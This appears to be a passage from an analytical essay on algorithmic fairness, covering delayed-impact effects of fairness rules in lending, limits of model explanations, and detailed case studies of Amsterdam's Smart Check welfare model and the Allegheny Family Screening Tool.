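*Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* reports a lending simulation in which equal approval rates lowered the Black group's expected credit score. The paper also gives a mathematical model of when this happens. If repaying a loan raises a borrower's score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150, lending raises the borrower's expected score only when their chance of repaying is above two-thirds. A bank that gains $1 from each repaid loan and loses $4 on each default can expect a profit only when that chance is above 80%.

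In an invented example, 100 people from a disadvantaged group apply for loans. Twenty have a 90% chance of repaying, 20 have a 75% chance, and 60 have a 50% chance. The bank lends to the safest applicants first.

| Loans to the group | Riskiest borrowers included | Average change in the group's score |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90% chance of repaying | +10.5 |
| 40 | 75% chance | +14.3 |
| 60 | 50% chance | +6.8 |
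| 80 | 50% chance | −0.8 |

A bank that cares only about profit makes 20 loans. If it has to approve advantaged and disadvantaged applicants at the same rate, the result depends on the rate it chooses. A rate of 40% is better for the disadvantaged group than no rule. At 60% the group's average score still rises, but by less than it would have without the rule, and at 80% it falls. The bank is most likely to set the rate too high when the disadvantaged group is small, because it then loses little profit by keeping the rate that suits the other group.

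Hardt and colleagues' rule, which requires equal approval rates among people who would repay, can also cause too much lending. In some circumstances, it makes the bank lend less to the disadvantaged group than it would if it only maximised profit. A bank that only maximises profit never lowers either group's average score in this model. That result assumes that any loan the bank expects to profit from also benefits the borrower on average, which may not hold for a lender that earns a lot from late fees.

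Fairness rules do better when the bank underestimates how likely the disadvantaged group is to repay. If the 60 riskiest applicants really had a 75% chance of repaying, making 80 loans would raise the group's average score by about 21.8 points. So a regulator has a better case for such a rule if they suspect that credit records understate how reliable some people are.

The model covers a single round of lending and leaves out any harm from being refused a loan, although someone who can't borrow to repair a car might lose their job. Credit scores are also a poor measure of how people's lives are going. So the table shows that a bank can't assume equal approval rates help, but not that it should ignore them.

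The paper suggests instead aiming at the effects directly, by choosing the loans that most improve the disadvantaged group's average score within a limit on how much profit the bank gives up. In the example, that means 40 loans if the profit limit allows it. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) takes a related approach, in which developers define a measure of later effects and require the trained model to keep within set limits on it. They can combine these limits with ordinary fairness rules. Engineers can then add a long-term effect to their list of requirements, but the bank first needs good evidence of how its loans affect people.

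### Can openness make people too confident?

Even a poor explanation of a system may make people trust it more. Datta and colleagues point to research in which data scientists overtrusted and misused tools for interpreting models because they didn't properly understand the output. An explanation is especially likely to mislead when it matches what someone already believes. A loan officer who distrusts people who change jobs often might see "three jobs in two years" among the reasons for a refusal, agree with it, and never notice that the applicant's income was entered with a zero missing.

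Two popular tools, LIME and SHAP, explain a complex model's decision by approximating the model with a simpler one, and the approximation can be wrong. Researchers have even trained discriminatory models to hide their bias from both tools, which is a form of "fairwashing". The tools work by altering an application and measuring how the score changes. The altered versions often look unlike any real application, for example a 19-year-old with 30 years of work experience. A model that recognises them can score them fairly and still discriminate on real applications.

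Giving people more information doesn't guarantee that they catch a system's mistakes either. The hospital in Obermeyer and colleagues' study gave doctors details from patients' records and asked them to consider for the programme anyone whose risk score was above the 55th percentile. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if the doctors had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9% if they had chosen those with the most predicted chronic conditions at each level of risk. This is only indirect evidence about transparency, because the doctors saw information about patients rather than an explanation of the algorithm, and administrative rules also affected who could enrol.

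The study is also a good argument for openness. Obermeyer and colleagues could find the cause of the bias because they had the algorithm's inputs, its predictions and the target it was trained on, which outside researchers rarely get. They also had time to analyse the records of nearly 50,000 patients. A busy doctor with one patient's file was much less likely to notice that equally ill people were getting different scores. Openness is therefore more useful when somebody has the time, skill and data to look for errors, and giving each user a short explanation may do little to meet those conditions.

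### Questions that get less attention

Concentrating on one value may also leave less time for other questions. In *The Myth of Complete AI-Fairness*, Dignum (2021) asks how fair "fair" algorithms are to the people who label the data. Many of these workers are poorly paid and work in poor conditions. A company could pass its fairness test by paying them to produce a more balanced dataset, yet treat them no better than before. Comparing approval rates would not reveal this, because the workers aren't among the applicants.

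Even efforts to remove bias can be too narrow, because people tend to correct the biases they already know about. Dignum describes a set of photographs of parliamentarians that researchers put together to balance race and gender. It was a useful response to the imbalance in earlier face datasets, but it wasn't balanced by age, and developers couldn't use it to train a system to recognise children.

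Another question is whether to use AI at all. Datta and colleagues warn against assuming that the best solution to a problem involves technology. They recommend first identifying what is unequal, then which reforms would help, and only then whether an algorithm could contribute to them. For the hospital, this could mean asking why Black patients receive less care before asking how to score them. A better score would get more of them into the programme, but it wouldn't provide transport to appointments.

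These are reasonable concerns, but it is hard to show that work on one value displaces work on another. Someone who spends a year on bias might otherwise have worked on making adverts more effective. Interest in one value can also lead people to larger questions. Narayanan may be right that the focus on COMPAS's error rates has distracted from the ethics of pretrial detention, but far fewer people might have heard of COMPAS without the controversy over racial bias.

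### Is the narrow work to blame?

People who work on a single value can reasonably reply that nobody can study everything at once, and that researchers make progress by isolating a problem and measuring it. If someone treats a fairness result as a verdict on the whole system, the mistake is the reader's, like that of a buyer who takes a certificate covering four subjects for a general endorsement.

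The health algorithm supports this reply, because a narrow study of racial bias led to a fix that a general discussion of whether the algorithm was ethical would probably have missed. Obermeyer and colleagues discovered that the algorithm was predicting the wrong thing and told the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million of its own patients. At the same risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. When the researchers and the manufacturer tried a target that combined predicted health with predicted costs, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

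Critics of narrow measures often still see a use for measurement. Mittelstadt and colleagues think fairness measures are helpful as warnings that a system may be treating groups differently, but object to using them to choose which model to deploy. Dignum argues that no system will ever be completely fair, so people need metrics and thresholds to decide how much unfairness to accept.

But while careful reading can prevent false confidence, it can't undo the harm that developers cause by optimising for the measure. When a method levels down, for example, the 50 applicants in group A lose their loans even if the bank correctly reports that it has only equalised approval rates. Accurate reporting also doesn't help borrowers who default on loans that a fairness rule led the bank to make.

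### How often does this happen?

The evidence shows more clearly that these mistakes happen than how common they are. The strongest evidence of a widespread mistake comes from health algorithms. Obermeyer and colleagues report that the Society of Actuaries judged the ten most widely used ones by how accurately they predicted costs. Non-profit hospitals and government agencies used similar tools. Treating cost as a stand-in for need was therefore normal in this industry. The tools may not all have been equally biased, though, and these findings are from 2019 or earlier.

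Levelling down is harder to count. Developers commonly report only the gap between groups, so a reader can't tell whether it closed because one group did better or because the other did worse. Mittelstadt and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty, but they also write that the "vast majority" of cases are unintentional and invisible. This is plausible, but it can't be based on a count of the invisible cases.

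Datta and colleagues, like Dignum, use examples to support their claims about misplaced trust and neglected questions, and don't estimate how often either occurs. Datta and colleagues also looked for rigorous assessments of AI systems in real-world use, and in 2022 could not identify any. Without such assessments, it is hard to know how many systems that did well on one value did badly on others.

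To get a real estimate, researchers could take a random sample of systems that have passed an audit, ask buyers what they think the pass means, and follow what happens to the people the systems affect. That would be slow and expensive. It would be much simpler for developers to start publishing each group's results now, before and after any attempt to make a model fairer. In the lending example, readers would need only two extra numbers to see that group A's approvals had fallen from 600 to 550.

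## Two public systems built to meet every value

Outsiders have followed two public systems unusually closely from design to use. One is Smart Check, a model that Amsterdam built to select welfare applications for investigation. The other is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which helps child welfare staff in and around Pittsburgh decide which reports of neglect to investigate. Officials worked through a long list of ethical requirements for each system, but people still disagree about whether the results were ethical.

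### Smart Check

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker reads the application and can pass it to investigators, who may demand bank records, summon the applicant or visit their home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to figures from a city official in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to investigate fewer people and find more real errors. Officials also knew how badly the national government's attempt to detect childcare benefit fraud had gone.

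They chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that lets people see how each input affects a prediction. It used 15 characteristics, including an applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them, such as postcodes. They trained the model on 3,400 past investigations.

The journalists who analysed the model published their method in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. Privacy law kept them from seeing individual records, so the city ran their tests and sent back totals. (Some of its reruns didn't exactly match its earlier results.)

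The city chose to measure fairness by the share of each group that the model wrongly flags, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Lighthouse Reports calculated this measure and three others for the first version of the model.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
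| Wrongly flagged, out of applicants who didn't need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

By the last measure the model was biased against Dutch applicants, and by the others against non-Dutch ones. The city's measure also has a weakness. The figures imply that 53% of the Dutch applicants and 40% of the non-Dutch ones didn't need investigating. If the model had wrongly flagged 13.7% of each group, it would have met the city's measure exactly, but it would still have flagged 34% of the non-Dutch applicants who didn't need investigating and 26% of the Dutch ones.

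The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte approved the project, but the Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, did not. After officials presented the plan in autumn 2021, the council's members persuaded them to use fewer inputs and exclude age. But in March 2022 the members wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and that the city should stop it. They added that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so using the algorithm was "disproportionate".

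Two months later, the city's analysts ran the model on recent applications. Investigators then checked the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The city ran the same test on its caseworkers and found that they wrongly flagged women more often than men, and Dutch citizens more often than non-citizens.

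The analysts then reweighted the training data. They gave more weight to past applicants with a Western nationality who had needed investigating and to those with a non-Western nationality who hadn't, and less weight to the rest. This weakened the link in the data between non-Western nationality and faulty applications, and the new model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of the two nationality groups. The analysts didn't try to correct any other gap, and the one between full-time parents and everyone else grew.

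By spring 2023 the city was confident enough to describe Smart Check in the public Algorithm Register. In the entry, *Researchworthiness*, the city claims that the model treats groups more equally than current practice does on almost all sensitive characteristics, judges applications better than staff do and leads to fewer unnecessary investigations. The entry lists a privacy assessment, a human rights assessment and training to stop staff trusting the model too much. Three different employees would handle a flagged application before anyone refused it.

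The city then tried the model on nearly 1,600 live applications. (Its register entry gives the pilot's dates as April to July 2023, while Lighthouse Reports gives June to August.) The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it wrongly flagged Dutch citizens more often than others. It led to more investigations instead of fewer, and its flags were about as likely to be right as the caseworkers' had been.

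The model's cut-off was probably too low, because staff had labelled more than half of the training cases as worth investigating, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. Raising it would have reduced the number of investigations, but the reversal of the bias is harder to explain. In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, cancelled the project. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on Deloitte.

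### Did the list work?

Someone who thinks a good list is enough can point out that Smart Check failed its own tests. The city had said that the model must treat groups equally and do better than caseworkers, but the model did neither. The list seems to have worked, since it led the city to abandon a bad system.

The facts mostly support this. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model wasn't discriminating. But his team wanted about 12 more months to improve it, so failing the tests didn't settle what to do next. Groot Wassink later said that a pilot that showed enormous bias would have been very difficult to justify, and that critics would have been right to object.

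The model had also passed almost every check before the pilot. In spring 2023 it was explainable, the privacy bodies had approved it, and its results were equal by nationality on the city's chosen measure. The computer scientist Hilde Weerts says in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination* that you can only really establish discrimination once it has happened. If so, the list worked in Amsterdam because officials tested the model on real applicants, who suffered the consequences of its mistakes. Even then, the city didn't check whether the model treated parents differently, but the journalists did and found that it was more likely to wrongly flag applicants with children.

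Transparency gives another reason for caution. Amsterdam still publishes the system's entry in its Algorithm Register, marked "Out of use" and last changed in September 2025. But the entry keeps the claims about equal treatment and effectiveness from before the pilot. Someone who read only the register could easily conclude that the city had given up a fair and accurate tool.

### Objections that came before the results

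The Participation Council sent its letter two months before the first bias test, so its members can't have been reacting to the results. The digital rights advocate Hans de Zwart, an informal adviser to the city, thought officials had used every tool the responsible-AI movement recommends on "something that is fundamentally a bad idea". Members of the elected city council learned about the project only in March 2023, the month officials had planned to start the pilot. One of them, Elisabeth IJmker, felt the city was informing them instead of asking them to vote.

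Suppose the pilot had succeeded and the model had flagged all of the 30 or so fraudulent applications out of 1,000, and no others. It would still have given risk scores to about 970 people who had done nothing fraudulent. Caseworkers already check innocent people by reading all 1,000 applications, so the objection would have to be that scoring them is worse than reading their forms, or that the problem is too small to justify such a system. Both positions are arguable, and a perfect fairness score wouldn't refute either.

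Proportionality was on the city's list, but the city and the Participation Council meant different things by it. In the register entry, the city argues that the model is proportionate because it leads to fewer needless investigations than before. The model did not achieve this in the pilot, but even if it had, that would not have answered the Council's question, which was whether 3% fraud justified the experiment at all.

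IJmker's complaint is harder to fit into the city's list, since none of the assessments in the register entry is about who should decide whether to profile welfare applicants. But the project belonged to a city government that answers to an elected council, and the official in charge did stop it. So the city failed to consult, which is less serious than a private company taking over the decision without permission.

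However, the objections were partly connected to the bias results. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, said the risk of a discriminatory system was "precisely one of the reasons" for opposing the pilot. De Zwart also questioned whether it is legitimate to judge people's future behaviour from data about the past. That concern applies less well to Smart Check, because the model assessed applications people had already submitted.

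### Back to the caseworkers

Cancelling Smart Check left the decisions with caseworkers, whom the city had found to be biased against women and Dutch citizens. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, describes cancelling it as a decision to return to a process with its own biases. The ethics consultant Jiahao Chen asks why we hold AI to a higher standard than people, and notes that nobody had tried to correct the caseworkers' bias systematically. The city promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

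In the pilot, the model's errors were biased in the same direction as the caseworkers' had been. This supports Berkers, because going back to caseworkers didn't obviously make the process fairer. But it also supports the city, because the model was meant to be an improvement. When the journalists asked van der Vliet about discrimination in the old process, she replied that the Participation Council had always said it was there.

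Comparing the model only with caseworkers is also too narrow. IJmker and a colleague discussed spending the money on more staff to deal with people in person. De Zwart suggested an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied. If these were realistic options, the model and the old process might both have been poor choices. Even if the model had been better than the caseworkers, it could still have been unacceptable, just as the less cruel of two bad laws can be.

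### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

The comparison with human decision-makers had a much larger role in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. The county's child welfare office gets reports of possible mistreatment from teachers, relatives, police and others. State law requires it to investigate alleged abuse, but staff called screeners decide whether to investigate most other reports, which mainly concern neglect. Before August 2016, screeners had no assessment tool, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024). They could look up a family's history in county records but had little guidance on how to use it.

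*Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) describes how the tool works. It uses birth records and data on past contact with child protection, courts, jail and other county services to predict whether the authorities will remove a child from home within two years. Race isn't an input. The tool gives each child a score from 1 to 20, but screeners see only the highest score in the household. If that score is above 17 and any child there is 16 or younger, the default is to investigate, and only a supervisor can overrule it.

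The county commissioned a review from the philosopher Tim Dare and the social work scholar Eileen Gambrill. *Ethical Analysis* (Dare and Gambrill, 2017) covers nine issues: consent, information about other family members, errors, stigma, race, staff training, whether help is effective, monitoring, and resources. This list is much broader than fairness, transparency and privacy.

They accept that families can't meaningfully consent to this use of their data. But they argue that a call about a child gives the county some reason to look, which it wouldn't have if it scored every baby at birth. They also assume that a diligent screener could already have looked up the same information. On errors and stigma, they argue that ethical questions about such tools are "essentially and unavoidably comparative". Screeners made mistakes and stigmatised families before the tool existed, so the question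 is whether the tool makes these problems better or worse.

Race was a harder problem because Black children in the county were almost three times as likely as white children to have contact with the child welfare system. If some of that difference came from bias, the tool could repeat that bias. Dare and Gambrill compare this with predictive policing, where records of biased stops lead to more stops of the same people. They think the Allegheny tool is different because a high score leads to a closer look at the family and then to help instead of punishment.

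They concluded that using the tool was "ethically appropriate", subject to their recommendations. The county had to train staff, restrict who saw the scores, keep monitoring the tool and pay for effective services. It was not to use the tool as an excuse to cut child protection budgets. They argued by analogy that diagnosing more asthma does little good if no effective treatment follows. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services agreed with their conclusions in its *Response to Ethical Analysis* (2017).

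Dare and Gambrill also write that it is hard to conceive of an ethical argument against using the most accurate instrument. Taken alone, that claim is too strong, because greater accuracy can make things worse, as with the persecuting state's face recognition. It is more reasonable in context, since they believe that investigations generally help children. But that belief is about what caseworkers do after the model gives a score, so no test of the model can confirm it.

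### Did the tool improve on human judgement?

The evidence is mixed but fairly encouraging. In *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool*, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019) compared about 31,000 children reported before the tool was introduced with about 34,000 reported afterwards. They counted a decision to investigate as accurate if the county then took further action or received another report about the child within 60 days. The accuracy of these decisions rose at first, but part of the gain faded, and faster for Black children. Decisions not to investigate may have become slightly less accurate. Among 11 screeners with enough cases in both periods, the tool made no significant difference to consistency, though the sample was probably too small to detect some changes.

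The same researchers later looked at longer-term outcomes. *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024), a summary by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, reports that the racial gap in removals within six months disappeared. That result wasn't statistically significant, though, and the later period included the first year of the pandemic.

Rittenhouse and colleagues studied 79,725 reports from 2010 to 2019. Before the tool, screeners were 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a report involving a Black child than one involving only white children. The tool reduced this gap by 3.3 points. It also reduced the gap in removals within three months by about 1.7 points, roughly half. In their preferred analysis, that second estimate is significant only at the 10% level. Both kinds of mistake also became less common.

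| Per 1,000 reports | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Not investigated, but a child removed within six months (white) | 15 | 12 |
| Not investigated, but a child removed within six months (Black) | 30 | 27 |
| Investigated, but no child removed within six months (white) | 370 | 356 |
| Investigated, but no child removed within six months (Black) | 428 | 412 |

Among the families with the highest scores, however, the county carried out more investigations that didn't lead to a removal, though it missed fewer serious cases. Rittenhouse and colleagues argue that leaving a child in a dangerous home is likely to be much worse than an unnecessary investigation, and that some of these investigations led to useful help. Someone who doubts that the two harms can be measured on the same scale could still accept the improvement among lower-risk families, where unnecessary investigations fell and missed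 cases stayed about the same.

Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan disclose that they built the tool under contract to the county, so an independent replication would be valuable. The paper found that the overall gap in investigations partly widened again after the first year, but the improvement lasted among the highest-risk reports, where the tool makes investigation the default.

That default may matter more than the score. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, reports on transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers ignored middling scores, paid attention to very high and very low ones, and were unlikely to change a decision to match the score. They explained disagreements by saying the algorithm gave too much weight to the past and lacked information about the context. The same model could therefore have very different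 effects in an office with different rules.

Human judgement may also have improved on the tool. *The Devil is in the Details*, an audit by the American Civil Liberties Union, cites research by Cheng and colleagues showing that racial disparities in investigations would have been larger if screeners had always followed the tool. Rittenhouse and colleagues reply that this is purely theoretical, because the county never meant the tool to work without people. The two findings are compatible, since screeners with the tool could do better than either screeners or the tool alone.

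### What the critics counted

The ACLU auditors focused on choices that the developers had treated as technical. One was to show only the highest score in a household. If a report is about a child with a score of 5 but a sibling has a score of 18, the whole family counts as high risk. Under this policy, 33% of Black households in the data would have been high risk, compared with 20% of other households. The number of children in each household didn't explain the difference.

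The auditors also objected to the use of data from jails, juvenile probation and public benefits. Some of these inputs record whether a person has *ever* been in a system, so a parent who once spent a night in the county jail carries the mark permanently. This input affected 65% of Black households and 40% of others. When the auditors removed the juvenile probation data and retrained the model, its AUC fell only from 0.739 to 0.737.

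Disability raised similar concerns. Fortune (2023) reported that the US Justice Department was scrutinising the tool after civil rights complaints, and ABA Journal's *Does artificial intelligence discriminate in child neglect case assessments?* describes one that a lawyer filed for the Hackney family. The county replied that such data "is predictive of the outcomes", as quoted in Reason's *Child Welfare Algorithm May Unfairly Target Disabled Parents, Complaints to DOJ Allege*. But the ACLU auditors found that removing behavioural health data reduced the AUC by less than 0.01. The data may therefore be predictive but add little to the model's accuracy, because other inputs carry much of the same information.

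The auditors explicitly declined to argue about whether the tool was "fair", because they thought a model could pass fairness tests and still make an oppressive system worse. Their disagreement with the ethical review is therefore largely about which questions to ask.

| Question | Dare and Gambrill | ACLU |
|---|---|---|
| What should we compare the tool with? | Screeners working without it | Other ways of designing it |
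| What is an investigation? | A chance to check the facts and offer help | Part of a system that watches and separates families, especially Black ones |
| May the county use these records? | Yes, screeners could already see them | Some reflect biased policing and mark people for life |
| What protects families from a wrong score? | Trained staff who use their own judgement | Very little, because families have no real way to contest it |
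| Who should make the design choices? | Not one of their nine issues | The public, because the choices are policy |

The most important disagreement is about whether investigations help or harm families. Part of the racial gap seems to have closed because the county investigated more high-risk white families. If investigations protect children, the children in those families gained protection that Black children already had. If investigations mostly do harm, the county levelled down by harming more white families. NCCPR (2019), an advocacy group that has often criticised the tool, accepted that it had reduced disparities in investigations, but "in the worst possible way". Error rates can't settle this disagreement, because both sides could accept every number in the evaluations and still disagree about whether investigations do good.

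It also affects whether the county met the reviewers' conditions. After the county introduced the tool, the chance that an investigated family had a case opened for services fell by 8 percentage points. The county attributes this to other policy changes, because the rate fell almost as much for abuse reports, which the tool didn't affect. That is a good reason not to blame the tool, but Dare and Gambrill made their approval depend on effective help, so an assessor would still need to check whether families were getting it some other way.

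Allegheny County still uses the tool. Its Department of Human Services reports on the web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* that the reviewers found the tool ethically appropriate, but leaves out their conditions. The department also describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm", although the model predicts whether the authorities will remove the child. Officials and a court decide on removal, so it may be a poor proxy for harm, much as healthcare costs were for illness.

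### What would test the sufficiency claim?

Neither system is a clear counterexample to the sufficiency claim. Smart Check failed on fairness and accuracy, and people dispute whether the Allegheny tool meets the values on its reviewers' list. For the same reasons, neither shows that a system became ethical by meeting every value. They do show that careful officials can follow most of the standard advice and still build a model that fails in use, and that some objections don't depend on how well a model performs. Two cases can't show how often either happens, especially since these are well known partly because they were controversial.

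A direct test would require officials to fix the list and its thresholds before building anything, and to ask the people affected to write down their objections at the same time. Independent assessors would then follow the system in live use for a year or more, checking its errors for every group and what happened to the people it flagged. If it met every threshold, they could check which objections remained. Smart Check would have come close to such a test if the pilot had succeeded, because the Participation Council had already put its objection in writing.

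Authority would need a separate test because two identical systems can differ in who had the right to choose them, as with the contact-tracing protocol. Researchers could compare two cities that get the same good results from the same model, where one city's elected council votes for it after a public debate and the other's learns of it the month it starts. Deciding whether that difference matters, and how much, would still require ethical argument.
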